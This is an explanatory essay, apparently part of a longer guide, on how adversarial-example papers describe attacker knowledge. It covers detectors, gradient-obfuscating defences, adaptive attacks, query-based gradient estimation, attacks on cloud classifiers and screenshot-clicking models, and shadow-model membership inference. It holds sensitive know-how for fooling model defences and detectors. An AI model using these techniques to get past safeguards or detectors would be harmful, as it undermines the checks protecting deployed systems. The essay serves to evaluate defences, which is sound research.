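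Djilani and colleagues suggest that attackers choose surrogates by the target's "perceived robustness", but they don't explain how an outsider would perceive it. The attacker might read the developer's documentation, or try both kinds of surrogate and see which one works. The second method uses feedback from the target instead of advance knowledge. Either is plausible for some services, but an attack paper should state which one it assumes.

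The BASES result in the last row assumes an attacker who knows more than that a defence is present. The adversarially trained surrogates included Swin-B, a smaller network from the same family as the target, Swin-L. The same research team had trained both networks with the same kind of defence. The attacker was therefore in the position of someone who knew roughly which defence and architecture the target had. The GHOST comparison is cleaner because both of its surrogates were WideResNet-101-2 networks, which are not from the target's family.

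None of this broke the defence. Square Attack, which has no surrogate and needs no knowledge of the defence, succeeded against Swin-L 8.65% of the time with up to 1,000 queries per image, slightly more often than GHOST with the well-chosen surrogate. Knowing about the defence multiplied GHOST's success rate by 15, but only because the rate was so close to zero without that knowledge.

A surrogate's description can also be out of date by the time the attack runs. LGV, one of the attacks that gained least, keeps training its surrogate at a high learning rate before it builds adversarial examples. Djilani and colleagues tested ten of the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and none classified a single image correctly. Ten GHOST variants of the same surrogate averaged 51.54% accuracy under the same attacks. So although the LGV attacker had downloaded a robust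 surrogate, the networks used to build the adversarial examples were no longer robust.

Djilani and colleagues disclose all of these choices and call the matched surrogates a form of adaptive attack, so they don't make the first error. A later author would make it by citing the 12.55% as the success rate of a black-box attack without mentioning the matched surrogates. The black-box results in the PGD paper could be misreported in the same way, since they depended on whether the attacker's copy of the model had the defence.

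### Detectors and attackers who don't know about them

The second error is easiest to see with detectors, because a detector is often a separate part that an attacker can overlook. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten detection methods from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists, so it builds adversarial examples for the unprotected classifier. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but not its parameters or the exact training data.

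These names describe knowledge of the detector, not of the classifier. The zero-knowledge attacker has the unprotected classifier's parameters, so it would count as white-box in many papers. Carlini and Wagner call the limited-knowledge test black-box, although the attacker in that test also has the classifier's parameters whenever the detector is a separate model.

An attacker who knows the detector can treat it and the classifier as one network. For a classifier with N classes, Carlini and Wagner add one more class, "adversarial", and give it the score

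G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

Here Z(x)ⱼ is the classifier's score for class j, and D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags the image. When D(x) is positive, the extra class scores higher than all the others, so the combined network classifies the image as adversarial. A gradient-based attack that pushes the combined network towards an ordinary wrong class therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector at once.

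The table compares the unaware attacker with one who knows the defence. The size of a change is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, relative to the distance the attack needs when there is no defence.

| Defence | Data set | Unaware attacker | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | 98.5% detected | 100% succeed, changes 10% larger |
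| Separate detector network | MNIST | 98% detected | 100% succeed, changes 13% larger |
| Dropout | MNIST | 75% detected | 98% succeed, changes 80% larger |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | Changes about five times as large, still invisible |
| Blurring | MNIST | 80% no longer fool the classifier | No increase in the size of the changes |

The dropout defence switches off random parts of the network, repeats the classification, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. It was the only one of the ten defences that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. Five of the ten added no robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

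Carlini and Wagner tested the extra-class defence of Grosse and colleagues by giving their limited-knowledge attacker half of the training set and training the defended network on the other half. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 5.3. When neither the attacker's network nor the target had the defence, the success rate was the same and the average change was 5.1. Hiding the parameters forced the attacker to make larger changes, but it would have done so without any defence. Against an attacker who knew the type of defence, the defence itself added about 4% to the size of the change.

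Knowledge of the defence may not explain quite all of the difference between this and the 98.5% detection rate. The limited-knowledge attacker's changes were also more than twice the size of the unaware attacker's, and larger changes may be harder for this defence to catch.

Tests with an unaware attacker are still worth running because a defence that fails them needs no further testing, though passing them means little. Carlini and Wagner found six of the ten methods much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker was unaware of the defence, as long as the attack was strong. One detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. It caught only 81% from Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, while wrongly flagging 28% of ordinary images.

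### Defences that hide the gradient

After 2017 more designers tested their defences against attackers who had the whole model, including the defence, but many of these attackers couldn't use what they knew. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine came with arguments for white-box robustness but no mathematical guarantee. Seven merely left the attacker without a useful gradient, an effect Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients.

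A defence can keep an attacker from getting a useful gradient in three ways. It may include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. It may make random changes, so that the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. Or it may run the input through so many calculations that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

An attacker who knows the defence can get round each of these. If a step g has no usable gradient but leaves the image nearly unchanged, the attacker runs the defence as usual and then ignores g when computing the gradient:

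∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at g(x)

Suppose a defence adds a step g to the classifier f, and the attacker can't use g's gradient. The attacker can instead find a smooth function that behaves like g and use its gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Without knowing how the defence works, the attacker can't choose a suitable replacement for g or draw from the right distribution.

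With these methods, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy against their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence encoded each pixel as a row of ones and zeros and added adversarial training. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which doesn't hide the gradient, still gave 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

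Instead of offering new definitions of the labels, Athalye and colleagues list what a developer might reveal or keep secret:

- the model's architecture and its weights
- the training algorithm and the training data
- the randomness used when the model runs, either its distribution or the actual values
- if the weights are secret, whether the attacker can send queries, and what the answers contain

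The list usefully adds randomness, which the schemes of Suciu, Suya, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum don't list separately. If a hospital rotates each X-ray by a random angle, an attacker who knows this can prepare for the whole range of angles, but the task is much easier for an attacker who knows the angle for the next X-ray. In their own attacks, Athalye and colleagues assumed knowledge of the distribution but not the values, and still broke the random defences. The list has no separate entry for a processing step such as blurring, so a reader who uses it should add one.

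They also say that in any convincing threat model, the attacker must at least know the architecture and the training algorithm and be able to send queries. Papernot and colleagues' attacker could only send queries, so it doesn't meet this minimum. The minimum makes sense only for papers on defences, so this isn't a fault in their work.

### Informed attackers who attack badly

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues broke or weakened all thirteen recent defences they examined. These had appeared at the three main machine learning conferences, and all claimed white-box robustness. Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how many published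 defences would fail. Some of the CIFAR-10 results follow.

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% |

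Mixup inference is the clearest example of how the attacker's knowledge changes the result. The defence blends each input with other images in a 60:40 ratio and averages the network's scores over 15 blends. Its designers devoted much of their paper to an attacker who didn't know about the blending. That attack left accuracy at 63.4%. Their own adaptive attack reduced it to about 57%, and Tramèr and colleagues' attack reduced it to 43.9%. Without the defence, the same network had 42.5% accuracy under attack. The apparent benefit shrank from about 21 percentage points to 1.4, although all of these attackers had the network's parameters.

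The designers' adaptive attack accounted for the defence incorrectly. It ran several separate attacks on each image and averaged the finished perturbations, none of which worked well. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in the attack and averaged the gradient at every step. The designers' paper described their attack one way in the main text and another way in the appendix, and only the code showed which version they had used.

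Calling an attack "adaptive" is therefore a claim about effort and skill as well as knowledge. Overturning the ensemble-diversity result took hardly any special knowledge. Its designers ran PGD for only ten steps, and making the steps three times larger reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 250 steps, accuracy fell to 10%, and repeated attempts and a second kind of attack brought it to zero. Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so an author can't meet the requirement for an adaptive attack by running a standard package.

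Three of the thirteen papers had no explicit adaptive analysis. In one of these, the defence compressed and reconstructed each image, and the designers checked only whether adversarial examples made for an unprotected classifier still worked afterwards. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the reconstruction and the classifier together, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 reported for a network with no defence.

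According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which is about models that handle images as well as text, researchers still propose defences that adaptive attacks then break, and no defence is satisfactory for deployed systems of this kind. That judgement is based largely on the studies of image classifiers described here, so it is weak evidence about defences built for language models.

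### Whether to assume that the attacker knows

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Designs are hard to keep secret, because employees leave and equipment is lost or stolen. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it in minutes, but replacing a design may take years.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies to machine learning defences in much the same way. Anyone can read about a published defence, and a company that uses one can't be sure its use will stay secret. Carlini and Wagner similarly argue, without naming Kerckhoffs, that a defence has to withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

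The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a defence often has nothing that works as well as a key. The weights could serve as one, but replacing them means retraining the model, and transfer attacks don't need them. Random values are easier to replace because the system can draw new ones for every image, but Athalye and colleagues broke randomised defences that kept these values secret. The lack of a good key makes the principle harder to meet in machine learning than in cryptography, and may partly explain why so few defences have met it.

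The best reply is that some real attackers don't know about the defence, and that this ignorance protects the system. The second claim has good evidence. Djilani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, which found that attacks were about seven times less effective when the attacker didn't know how the system prepared its inputs. GHOST's 0.53% with an ordinary surrogate also supports it. The designers of one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke, which rebuilds each image from patches of clean ones, also suggested that it might resist attacks better if the attacker didn't know the exact process.

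But this protection may not last. Sitawarin and colleagues also designed attacks that took the preparation of inputs into account, and these easily overcame it. An attacker who suspects a defence can try a second surrogate with little effort. A result against an unaware attacker can help somebody who runs a system with an unpublished defence estimate the risk from today's attackers. It can't support a claim that the model is robust, and a paper that reports it has to say that the attacker didn't know about the defence.

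The main result in a defence paper should come from an attacker who knows about the defence. Tramèr and colleagues recommend moving tests with an unaware attacker to an appendix, as a sanity check. Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that the enemy knows the design, is a cautious basis for testing a defence. It doesn't justify calling an attack black-box, though, because outsiders may not have that knowledge. An attack paper should report results with and without knowledge of the defence, as Djilani and colleagues did.

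### Signs of what the attacker knew

In a defence paper, the most reliable sign of what the attacker knew about the defence is what the attack computed its gradient on. If it used the classifier alone, and the researchers applied the defence only when they measured the result, the attacker was unaware of the defence, whatever the paper calls the attack. Phrases such as "adversarial examples generated on the original model" usually mean this, and so does "oblivious". If the gradient covered the classifier and the defence together, the attacker knew about the defence. When the paper's description is vague, the code shows which gradient the attack used, as it did for Mixup inference.

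An adaptive attack should also contain something specific to the defence, such as a loss term for evading the detector or an average over the defence's random choices. A long list of standard attacks is no substitute. The ensemble-diversity paper used several standard attacks, but three of them were nearly the same method, so when one failed the others were likely to fail too.

The numbers can reveal an adaptive attack that didn't work properly. Tramèr and colleagues treat it as a warning if an adaptive attack does little better than one that ignores the defence. Athalye and colleagues give several others, some of which also appear in Carlini and colleagues' guidelines:

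- Attacks without the gradient do better than attacks with it. The defence that encoded pixels as ones and zeros had 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack, but 67% against examples transferred from another network.
- A single large step does better than many small ones.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget hardly increases the success rate, or an unlimited one doesn't bring it to 100%.

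The error-correcting-codes paper clearly shows the last sign. It reported nearly 40% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, so no classifier could do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper presented the falling accuracy as evidence that the defence was sound, but Tramèr and colleagues took the same figure as a sign that the attack was failing.

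These signs show that the attack was poor, but they don't prove that the attacker was unaware of the defence. The reader still has to find out whether the attacker lacked knowledge or used a bad method. A defence may also pass all of these checks and still fail. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected asymmetrical adversarial training to resist their attacks, because its designers seemed to have done everything right, but then found a single flaw, a poorly chosen loss function.

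A reader of an attack paper can check whether the surrogates and settings change with the target. If they are the same for defended and undefended targets, the attacker doesn't need to know which targets are defended. If the surrogates are adversarially trained only when the target is, or if the authors tuned the settings separately for each defence, the attacker knew about the defence. Results against a single defence are harder to judge because there is nothing to compare them with. In that case, the reader can ask why an attacker with no information about the defence would have chosen that surrogate. If the only sensible answer involves the defence, "black-box (knows that the target is adversarially trained)" describes the attack better than "black-box" alone.

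## Check what the attacker learned from the target model

An attacker who can't see inside the target model can still learn a great deal from its answers. Papers often describe this part of the threat model only by what the attacker lacks, usually access to the gradient. An attack can fit that description even if it uses nearly all its queries to estimate the gradient. Researchers may also use the target's answers without counting those queries, for example by keeping whichever attack settings worked best on the target.

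### Measuring a gradient with queries

Suppose a service returns a score s(x) for the correct label of an image x. A white-box attacker computes how s changes with each pixel value. A query attacker can measure the same thing by changing one value slightly and asking again. Let eᵢ be a pattern that is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else, and let h be a small step. If s is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

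s(x + h·eᵢ) = s(x) + h·∂s/∂xᵢ + (h²/2)·∂²s/∂xᵢ² + …

s(x − h·eᵢ) = s(x) − h·∂s/∂xᵢ + (h²/2)·∂²s/∂xᵢ² − …

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels s(x) and the squared terms. Dividing by 2h then gives the two-sided finite-difference estimate:

∂s/∂xᵢ ≈ [s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Its error shrinks in proportion to h². The attacker needs only the scores, and repeating the measurement for every i gives the whole gradient.

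The difficulty is the number of queries. VGG19 and ResNet, two common types of image classifier, require inputs of 224 × 224 pixels, according to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023). A colour image of that size has three values per pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 in total. A full two-sided estimate takes two queries per value, or 301,056, and twenty steps of PGD would take just over six million. A one-sided estimate, which compares each changed image with the original, needs only 150,529 queries, but its error shrinks with h instead of h².

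The attacker can't make h as small as they like, either. An ordinary image file stores whole brightness levels, so the smallest possible change is one level. If the service rounds its scores, changing one pixel by h may not change the rounded score, and the estimate for that pixel is then zero. A larger h is more likely to change the rounded score but makes the approximation worse.

### Getting by with fewer queries

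Practical attacks accept a rougher estimate. Instead of changing one value at a time, the attacker can change all of them at once by a random pattern u. The difference between the two scores then shows how steeply s rises in the direction of u. The attacker repeats this for k patterns and averages them, giving each a weight equal to its measured slope:

g = (1/k) · Σⱼ { [s(x + h·uⱼ) − s(x − h·uⱼ)] / 2h } · uⱼ

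If the entries of each pattern are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, g equals the true gradient on average, apart from the finite-difference error. Computing g with 50 patterns takes 100 queries. The estimate is very noisy. For an image with 150,528 values, the cosine of the angle between g and the true gradient is typically about √(50/150,528), or 0.018, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. An attacker can still use it, because over many steps the correct part adds up while the random errors partly cancel.

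Neighbouring pixels often affect the score in similar ways, so the attacker can also change them together. Dividing the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels leaves 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 values to measure, which takes 4,704 queries. The estimate misses any detail smaller than a block.

A surrogate model can save even more queries, because its gradient suggests which directions to test. Park, Miller and McLaughlin showed in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* that this works with a target that returns only labels. Their attack, SQBA, starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and moves it towards the original. It follows the surrogate's gradients until they stop helping, then switches to estimating the target's gradient from its labels. To make that estimate, the attacker applies small random changes to an image close to the decision boundary, where the target's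 label changes. The attacker weights each change +1 if the target still misclassifies the image and −1 if the target classifies it correctly. The weighted average of the changes points roughly along the target's gradient.

The table shows success rates against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In all five rows, the attacker uses only the target's labels and has the same limit on the size of the change.

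| Attack | Surrogate | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | None | 1.2% | 60.5% |
| Sign-Opt | None | 8.5% | 32.1% |
| Biased-BA | GoogLeNet | 3.0% | 30.3% |
| SQBA | GoogLeNet | 28.1% | 79.2% |
| SQBA | MobileNet-V2 | 38.4% | 82.0% |

The better version of SQBA succeeded more often with 100 queries than HSJA did with 500 (33.2%). Biased-BA used the same GoogLeNet surrogate and did much worse, so the surrogate alone doesn't explain SQBA's advantage. But Park and colleagues list no baseline like the hybrid attack in Suya and colleagues' rerun. Such a baseline would run HSJA only on images whose surrogate-made adversarial example fails against the target.

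Other label-only attacks don't use a surrogate. Wang, Zuo and colleagues, in *ADBA*, compare possible directions by approximating where the decision boundary lies. They consider label-only attacks the most serious threat to real applications, because many products show users only a label.

### Whether "gradient-free" and "black-box" are fair names

Park and colleagues describe query attacks as using "gradient-free" optimisation to estimate gradients. This follows normal usage in optimisation, where a gradient-free method is not given derivatives but may still estimate them from the function's values.

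"Gradient-free" is a misleading description of what the attacker knows when the attack estimates the gradient from scores. A developer could think that the attack doesn't depend on gradient information, or that withholding the gradient keeps such information from outsiders. "No access to the target's gradient; estimates it from scores" is longer but prevents both mistakes. "Gradient-free" suits Square Attack better, since that attack never estimates the gradient.

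"Black-box" is a fair name for an attack that estimates the gradient from queries alone, because the attacker learns everything through the interface that ordinary users have. The name is harder to defend when the attacker also has a surrogate. Park and colleagues write that black-box attackers can only observe the target's inputs and outputs, yet they assume that "a surrogate model which well clones the target model is given". They justify this by saying that pretrained models are easily available, and they use surrogates with a different architecture from the target. But the surrogates classify the same ten CIFAR-10 categories as the target, with nearly the same accuracy. A better description of the attack is "black-box (labels only, up to 1,000 queries, pretrained surrogate for the same task)".

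### What the experimenter needs and what the attacker gets

Every experiment needs the target's predictions at the end, to count successful attacks, and many also need them at the start. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020), for example, keeps only the test images that both the surrogate and the target classify correctly. An attacker would have to query the target to apply this filter, but doesn't need the filter, because it doesn't affect how the attack alters any image.

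A reader can separate the two uses by asking whether a different output from the target would have led the attacker to submit a different image. If so, the output is part of the attacker's knowledge and belongs in the query count. If it would have changed only the published percentage, the output is part of the measurement.

| Use of the target's answers | Could it change the submitted image? | How to report it |
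|---|---|---|
| Leaving out images the target already gets wrong | No | As part of the measurement |
| Counting successes after one attempt per image | No | As part of the measurement |
| Making ten versions of an image and keeping one that works | Yes | As up to ten queries per image |
| Choosing the settings or the stopping point that works best | Yes | As queries before the attack |
| Choosing the surrogate that works best | Yes | As queries before the attack |

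Keeping the best of several versions can greatly raise the success rate. If each version independently has a 20% chance of fooling the target, at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Versions of the same image tend to succeed or fail together, so the real gain is usually smaller. Even so, a paper that counts an image as a success when any of ten versions works is describing an attacker who can make ten attempts on the target.

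### Settings chosen on the target

In principle, a transfer attack needs no outputs from the target model before the final attempt. But the attacker still has to choose the attack's settings, and it's often unclear what that choice was based on.

The number of steps is one such setting. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) reports that examples from the MI attack, a common transfer attack, transferred best at an intermediate step and less well at the last one. To compare methods fairly, the paper uses leave-one-out validation, which chooses the step for each image from the results for all the other images. An image's own result therefore doesn't influence its stopping point, but the choice still relies on the target's outputs for the other images at every step. With 1,000 images and 100 steps, that would mean up to 100,000 outputs.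 The procedure is a reasonable way to compare methods at their best, but a no-box attacker couldn't carry it out.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) varies the size of the neighbourhood its attack samples around each image and measures success on the black-box targets. Success peaked at twice the perturbation budget for ordinary targets but kept rising beyond that for adversarially trained ones. To choose the best size, an attacker would therefore have to know whether the target was adversarially trained, or try several sizes on it.

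*Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2021) compares surrogates trained with different numbers of attack steps. Success on its eight CIFAR-10 targets rose up to seven steps, the paper's default, and tended to fall after that. The authors may have made a lucky or well-informed choice of seven and checked it afterwards, or they may have chosen it because it did best on the targets. The results would look the same either way.

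A chart of attack success against a setting shows whether the result depends on choosing that setting precisely, but it doesn't prove that anyone tuned the attack on the target. That depends on when the authors fixed the value and which models they used to choose it. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* says that its transfer results would probably improve if the settings were tuned for each situation, which suggests that the published figures don't include that advantage.

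Part of the gain from tuning can be chance. Suppose ten settings are equally good, each with a true success rate of 50%, and the researchers test each on 1,000 images. The typical random error is about 1.6 percentage points, and the best of ten independent results would be about 2.4 points too high on average. Testing all ten on the same images makes their errors more alike, which reduces this bias. A bigger concern is a setting that actually suits the target better. The higher success rate is then real, but it applies only to an attacker who could find that setting.

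The choice of surrogate can matter more than any of these settings. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, found that a transfer attack may do far worse than an ordinary query attack if the attacker picks the surrogate at random. Their method, FiT, uses a few preliminary queries to the target to select a good one. They state this openly, so readers can include the queries in the threat model. A paper that reports only its best pairing of surrogate and target has made the same kind of selection without counting the queries it took.

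Authors can avoid the problem by choosing every setting on one group of models and reporting results on another, just as developers keep test data separate from training data. The two groups should differ in the ways the claim covers. If a paper claims success against unknown defences, for instance, the models used for tuning shouldn't have the same defence as the final targets.

### Input size, preprocessing and labels

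A service usually processes a customer's image before passing it to the network. It may decompress the file, shrink the image, crop the edges and rescale the values. Many experiments skip these steps and give the network the attacker's altered image in its final form, so the attacker controls exactly what the network receives. To do this, an attacker would need to know the input size and have access to a point inside the system.

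*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that many earlier transfer papers fed adversarial examples straight to the target without its usual resizing and cropping. The attacks did worse when the researchers restored each target's default preprocessing. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes an attacker who can alter images after a filter from one who can alter them only before it, for example by taking over a camera. It describes the second attacker as more realistic and reports that filtering greatly weakened some white-box attacks.

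A more recent example is *MissClick* (2026), an attack on models that look at a screenshot and give the coordinates of the place to click. *MissClick* prepared the attack without taking preprocessing into account, then applied either JPEG compression or a slight blur to the altered screenshots. Untargeted success fell from 75.07% to below 21% on the model OS-Atlas, and from 72.93% to below 17% on another model, UGround. Targeted success fell below 5% on both. The preprocessing also reduced OS-Atlas's accuracy on unaltered screenshots from 84.20% to 79.25% with JPEG and to 80.82% with blurring.

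*MissClick* warns that these results don't establish robustness against an attack designed with the preprocessing in mind. Knowing how a service prepares images may therefore increase an attack's success rate several times over, and authors should state when they assume this knowledge, even if it is easy to guess.

Knowing how a system resizes images can even be enough for an attack, without any knowledge of the network. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks* describes image-scaling attacks, in which the attacker alters a large image so that it looks normal at full size but becomes a different image of the attacker's choice when the system shrinks it. The attacker needs to know which pixels the shrinking step will use, and that depends on the input size and the scaling method.

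Papers also commonly assume that the attacker knows the list of possible labels. In a targeted attack, the attacker has to choose a label that the target can output. An outsider may be able to find the list in the service's documentation or collect it through queries. In an untargeted attack, the list may matter only to the experimenter, who has to decide which outputs are wrong.

### The 2025 test against a cloud service

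Tests on cloud services avoid several of these problems because the attacker has to send an ordinary image and work with whatever the service returns. Researchers have claimed attack success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, an ICLR workshop paper, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) argue that common mistakes in research papers make such attacks look more effective against cloud services than they are.

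One mistake is to add the perturbation after JPEG encoding and resizing, which gives the attacker the network's input shape and lets them bypass both steps. Another is to send pixel values that an image file couldn't contain. Both make the attack easier than it would be for a customer who can only upload files.

Their experiments used DeepAPI, an open-source cloud service for image classification that the researchers built. They ran three attacks, SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits, on ImageNet photographs with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. They ran them against classifiers on a local computer and through DeepAPI. SimBA changes randomly chosen pixels and keeps the changes that lower the correct label's score, while Bandits estimates the gradient.

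| Attack | Success through the service | Queries through the service |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA | About 5%, much the same as on local models | About the same; most attempts used all 1,000 |
| Square Attack | Lower than on local models | More than on local models |
| Bandits | Much lower than on local models | More than on local models |

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom's *Distributed Black-box Attack against Image Classification Cloud Services* (2022), which grew into the workshop paper, attributes the losses to image size. Square Attack had to search a full-resolution image, where many more changes are possible. A photograph of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, for example, has about 20 times as many values as the 224 × 224 version. Bandits had a further problem because the resizing method used only some of the original pixels. Changing the others did not affect the score, so the gradient measured for those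 pixels was zero.

SimBA did just as badly on local models, so the gap between its 5% and the published 95% doesn't show that the cloud service stopped the attack. The evidence about the cloud comes from Square Attack and Bandits, and Wu and colleagues give their success rates only in charts. Neither attack was adjusted for resizing. An attacker who guessed the input size could make changes in larger blocks that survive the shrinking, and might recover some of the lost success rate. The experiment is good evidence that laboratory figures don't carry over automatically to cloud services, but weak evidence that those services are hard to attack.

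Time was as much of an obstacle as the number of queries. The researchers used only 100 images in part of the study because the experiments took 120 hours, and they estimated that 1,000 images could take over 50 days. Sending queries in parallel cut the total time by a factor of about five without much change in success rates. Money is less of a problem for attacks of this size. Wu and colleagues give a price of about $1 per 1,000 requests, so an attack with 1,000 queries costs about $1, while a single full two-sided gradient estimate would cost about $301.

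### Tests on commercial services

DeepAPI is not a commercial product, and tests on commercial services have produced very different success rates, some as high as those from laboratories, as in Papernot and colleagues' early tests. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports a success rate of almost 90% on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, with two queries per image. The attack needed few queries because it used a substitute model, and the query count doesn't show that. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* reports rates approaching 100% against image detectors on major cloud platforms, using a few thousand queries.

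These high rates need to be compared with a baseline of simple image changes. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) fooled the same four companies' services about 100% of the time with changes such as noise and rotation. If an untargeted attack succeeds 90% of the time on a service that rotation fools just as often, the result is weak evidence that the attack's surrogate or gradient helped. The comparison has to allow both methods the same amount of visible change, since a rotated photograph may look far more altered than an adversarial example.

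*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), the broadest of these tests, is less favourable to the attacker. It tried 180 combinations of settings on four commercial platforms, for object recognition and gender classification. Transfer attacks did poorly on average, but some designs succeeded consistently, and for objects the paper recommends the simple one-step FGSM. The average result is what an attacker should expect when choosing settings without guidance. An attacker who picks the best combinations because they already know what works on these platforms has again tuned the attack on the target, unless they learned it elsewhere.

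*Transferability of White-box Perturbations* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) continues the research on commercial services, presenting query-efficient attacks that use perturbations from white-box models. The literature doesn't support a single success rate for "black-box attacks on the cloud", because attacks that use a surrogate assume a different attacker from attacks that use only queries, and the tests also differ in their images, limits and criteria for success.

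Those rules are harder to set for a real service than in a laboratory. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* identifies two problems. A service may return several labels for one image, and its labels may not match those of the test data. Suppose a photograph of a beagle first gets "dog", "pet" and "grass", and after the attack gets "animal", "grass" and "dog". One researcher would count this as a success because the top label changed, and another would count it as a failure because "dog" is still on the list.

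A successful test on a commercial service shows that someone with a customer's access and the researchers' surrogate model and data could fool that service on that date. It can't show that the surrogate shared no data with the target, because companies rarely disclose what they trained on. A failed test is harder to interpret, since the cause might be the network, the resizing, a hidden defence or a mismatch in labels. The company may also change the model without notice, in which case researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly.

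Running the same attack on a local model and behind a service the researchers control, as Wu and colleagues did, gives much better evidence about causes. Researchers can add a smaller test on a commercial service to see whether the attack works there at all. For that test, they should record the date, the image format and size, every request they sent while developing the attack, and the success rate of a simple change, such as noise, at the same budget.

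## Apply the same checks to privacy, poisoning and language-model attacks

The checks on data, defence and feedback also work for attacks that don't alter images, though the hidden assumptions take different forms. Membership inference, for example, tests whether a particular record was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, finding out that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they have the disease. Papers usually call these attacks black-box because the attacker only sends queries to the target model. But the standard method also needs data and knowledge of the target's training that few outsiders have.

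### How shadow models work

Many models are more confident about the records they learned from than about new ones. An attacker can see how confident the target is, but doesn't know what level of confidence indicates a training record. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, found this out by training imitations of the target, which they called shadow models. The attack has five steps:

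1. The attacker collects records similar to the target's training data and gives each shadow model a random selection of them.
2. The attacker trains each shadow model in much the same way as the target's owner trained the target.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and marks the answers "in", then queries it with an equal number of other records and marks those answers "out".
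4. The attacker trains a classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" answers from "out" answers. There is one attack model for each of the target's classes, because confidence varies between classes.
5. The attacker sends the record in question to the target and gives the answer to the attack model.

A shadow model is a kind of surrogate, but the attacker uses it to learn how training affects a model's outputs and doesn't need the shadow model's gradient.

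Shokri and colleagues describe their setting as the most difficult one, in which the attacker can only send black-box queries. But their attacker also has data distributed similarly to the target's training data, which alone makes the attack gray-box under NIST's general definitions. The attacker also either knows the target's architecture and training algorithm or can use the same commercial service that trained it. The attacker knows the correct label of the record being tested and receives the target's confidence score for every class.

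The researchers tested what the data were worth on a model that Google's service had trained to sort customers by their purchases. Precision is the share of flagged records that really were in the training set, and recall is the share of training records that the attack flagged. Half of the test records were members of the training set, so the accuracy follows from the precision P and the recall R:

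accuracy = ½ · [R + 1 − R · (1/P − 1)]

| Data for the shadow models | Precision | Recall | Accuracy by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records from the same collection | 93.5% | 99.4% | 96% |
| Artificial records based on how often customers bought each product | 79.5% | 99.1% | 87% |
| Artificial records made by querying the target | 89.6% | 52.6% | 73% |

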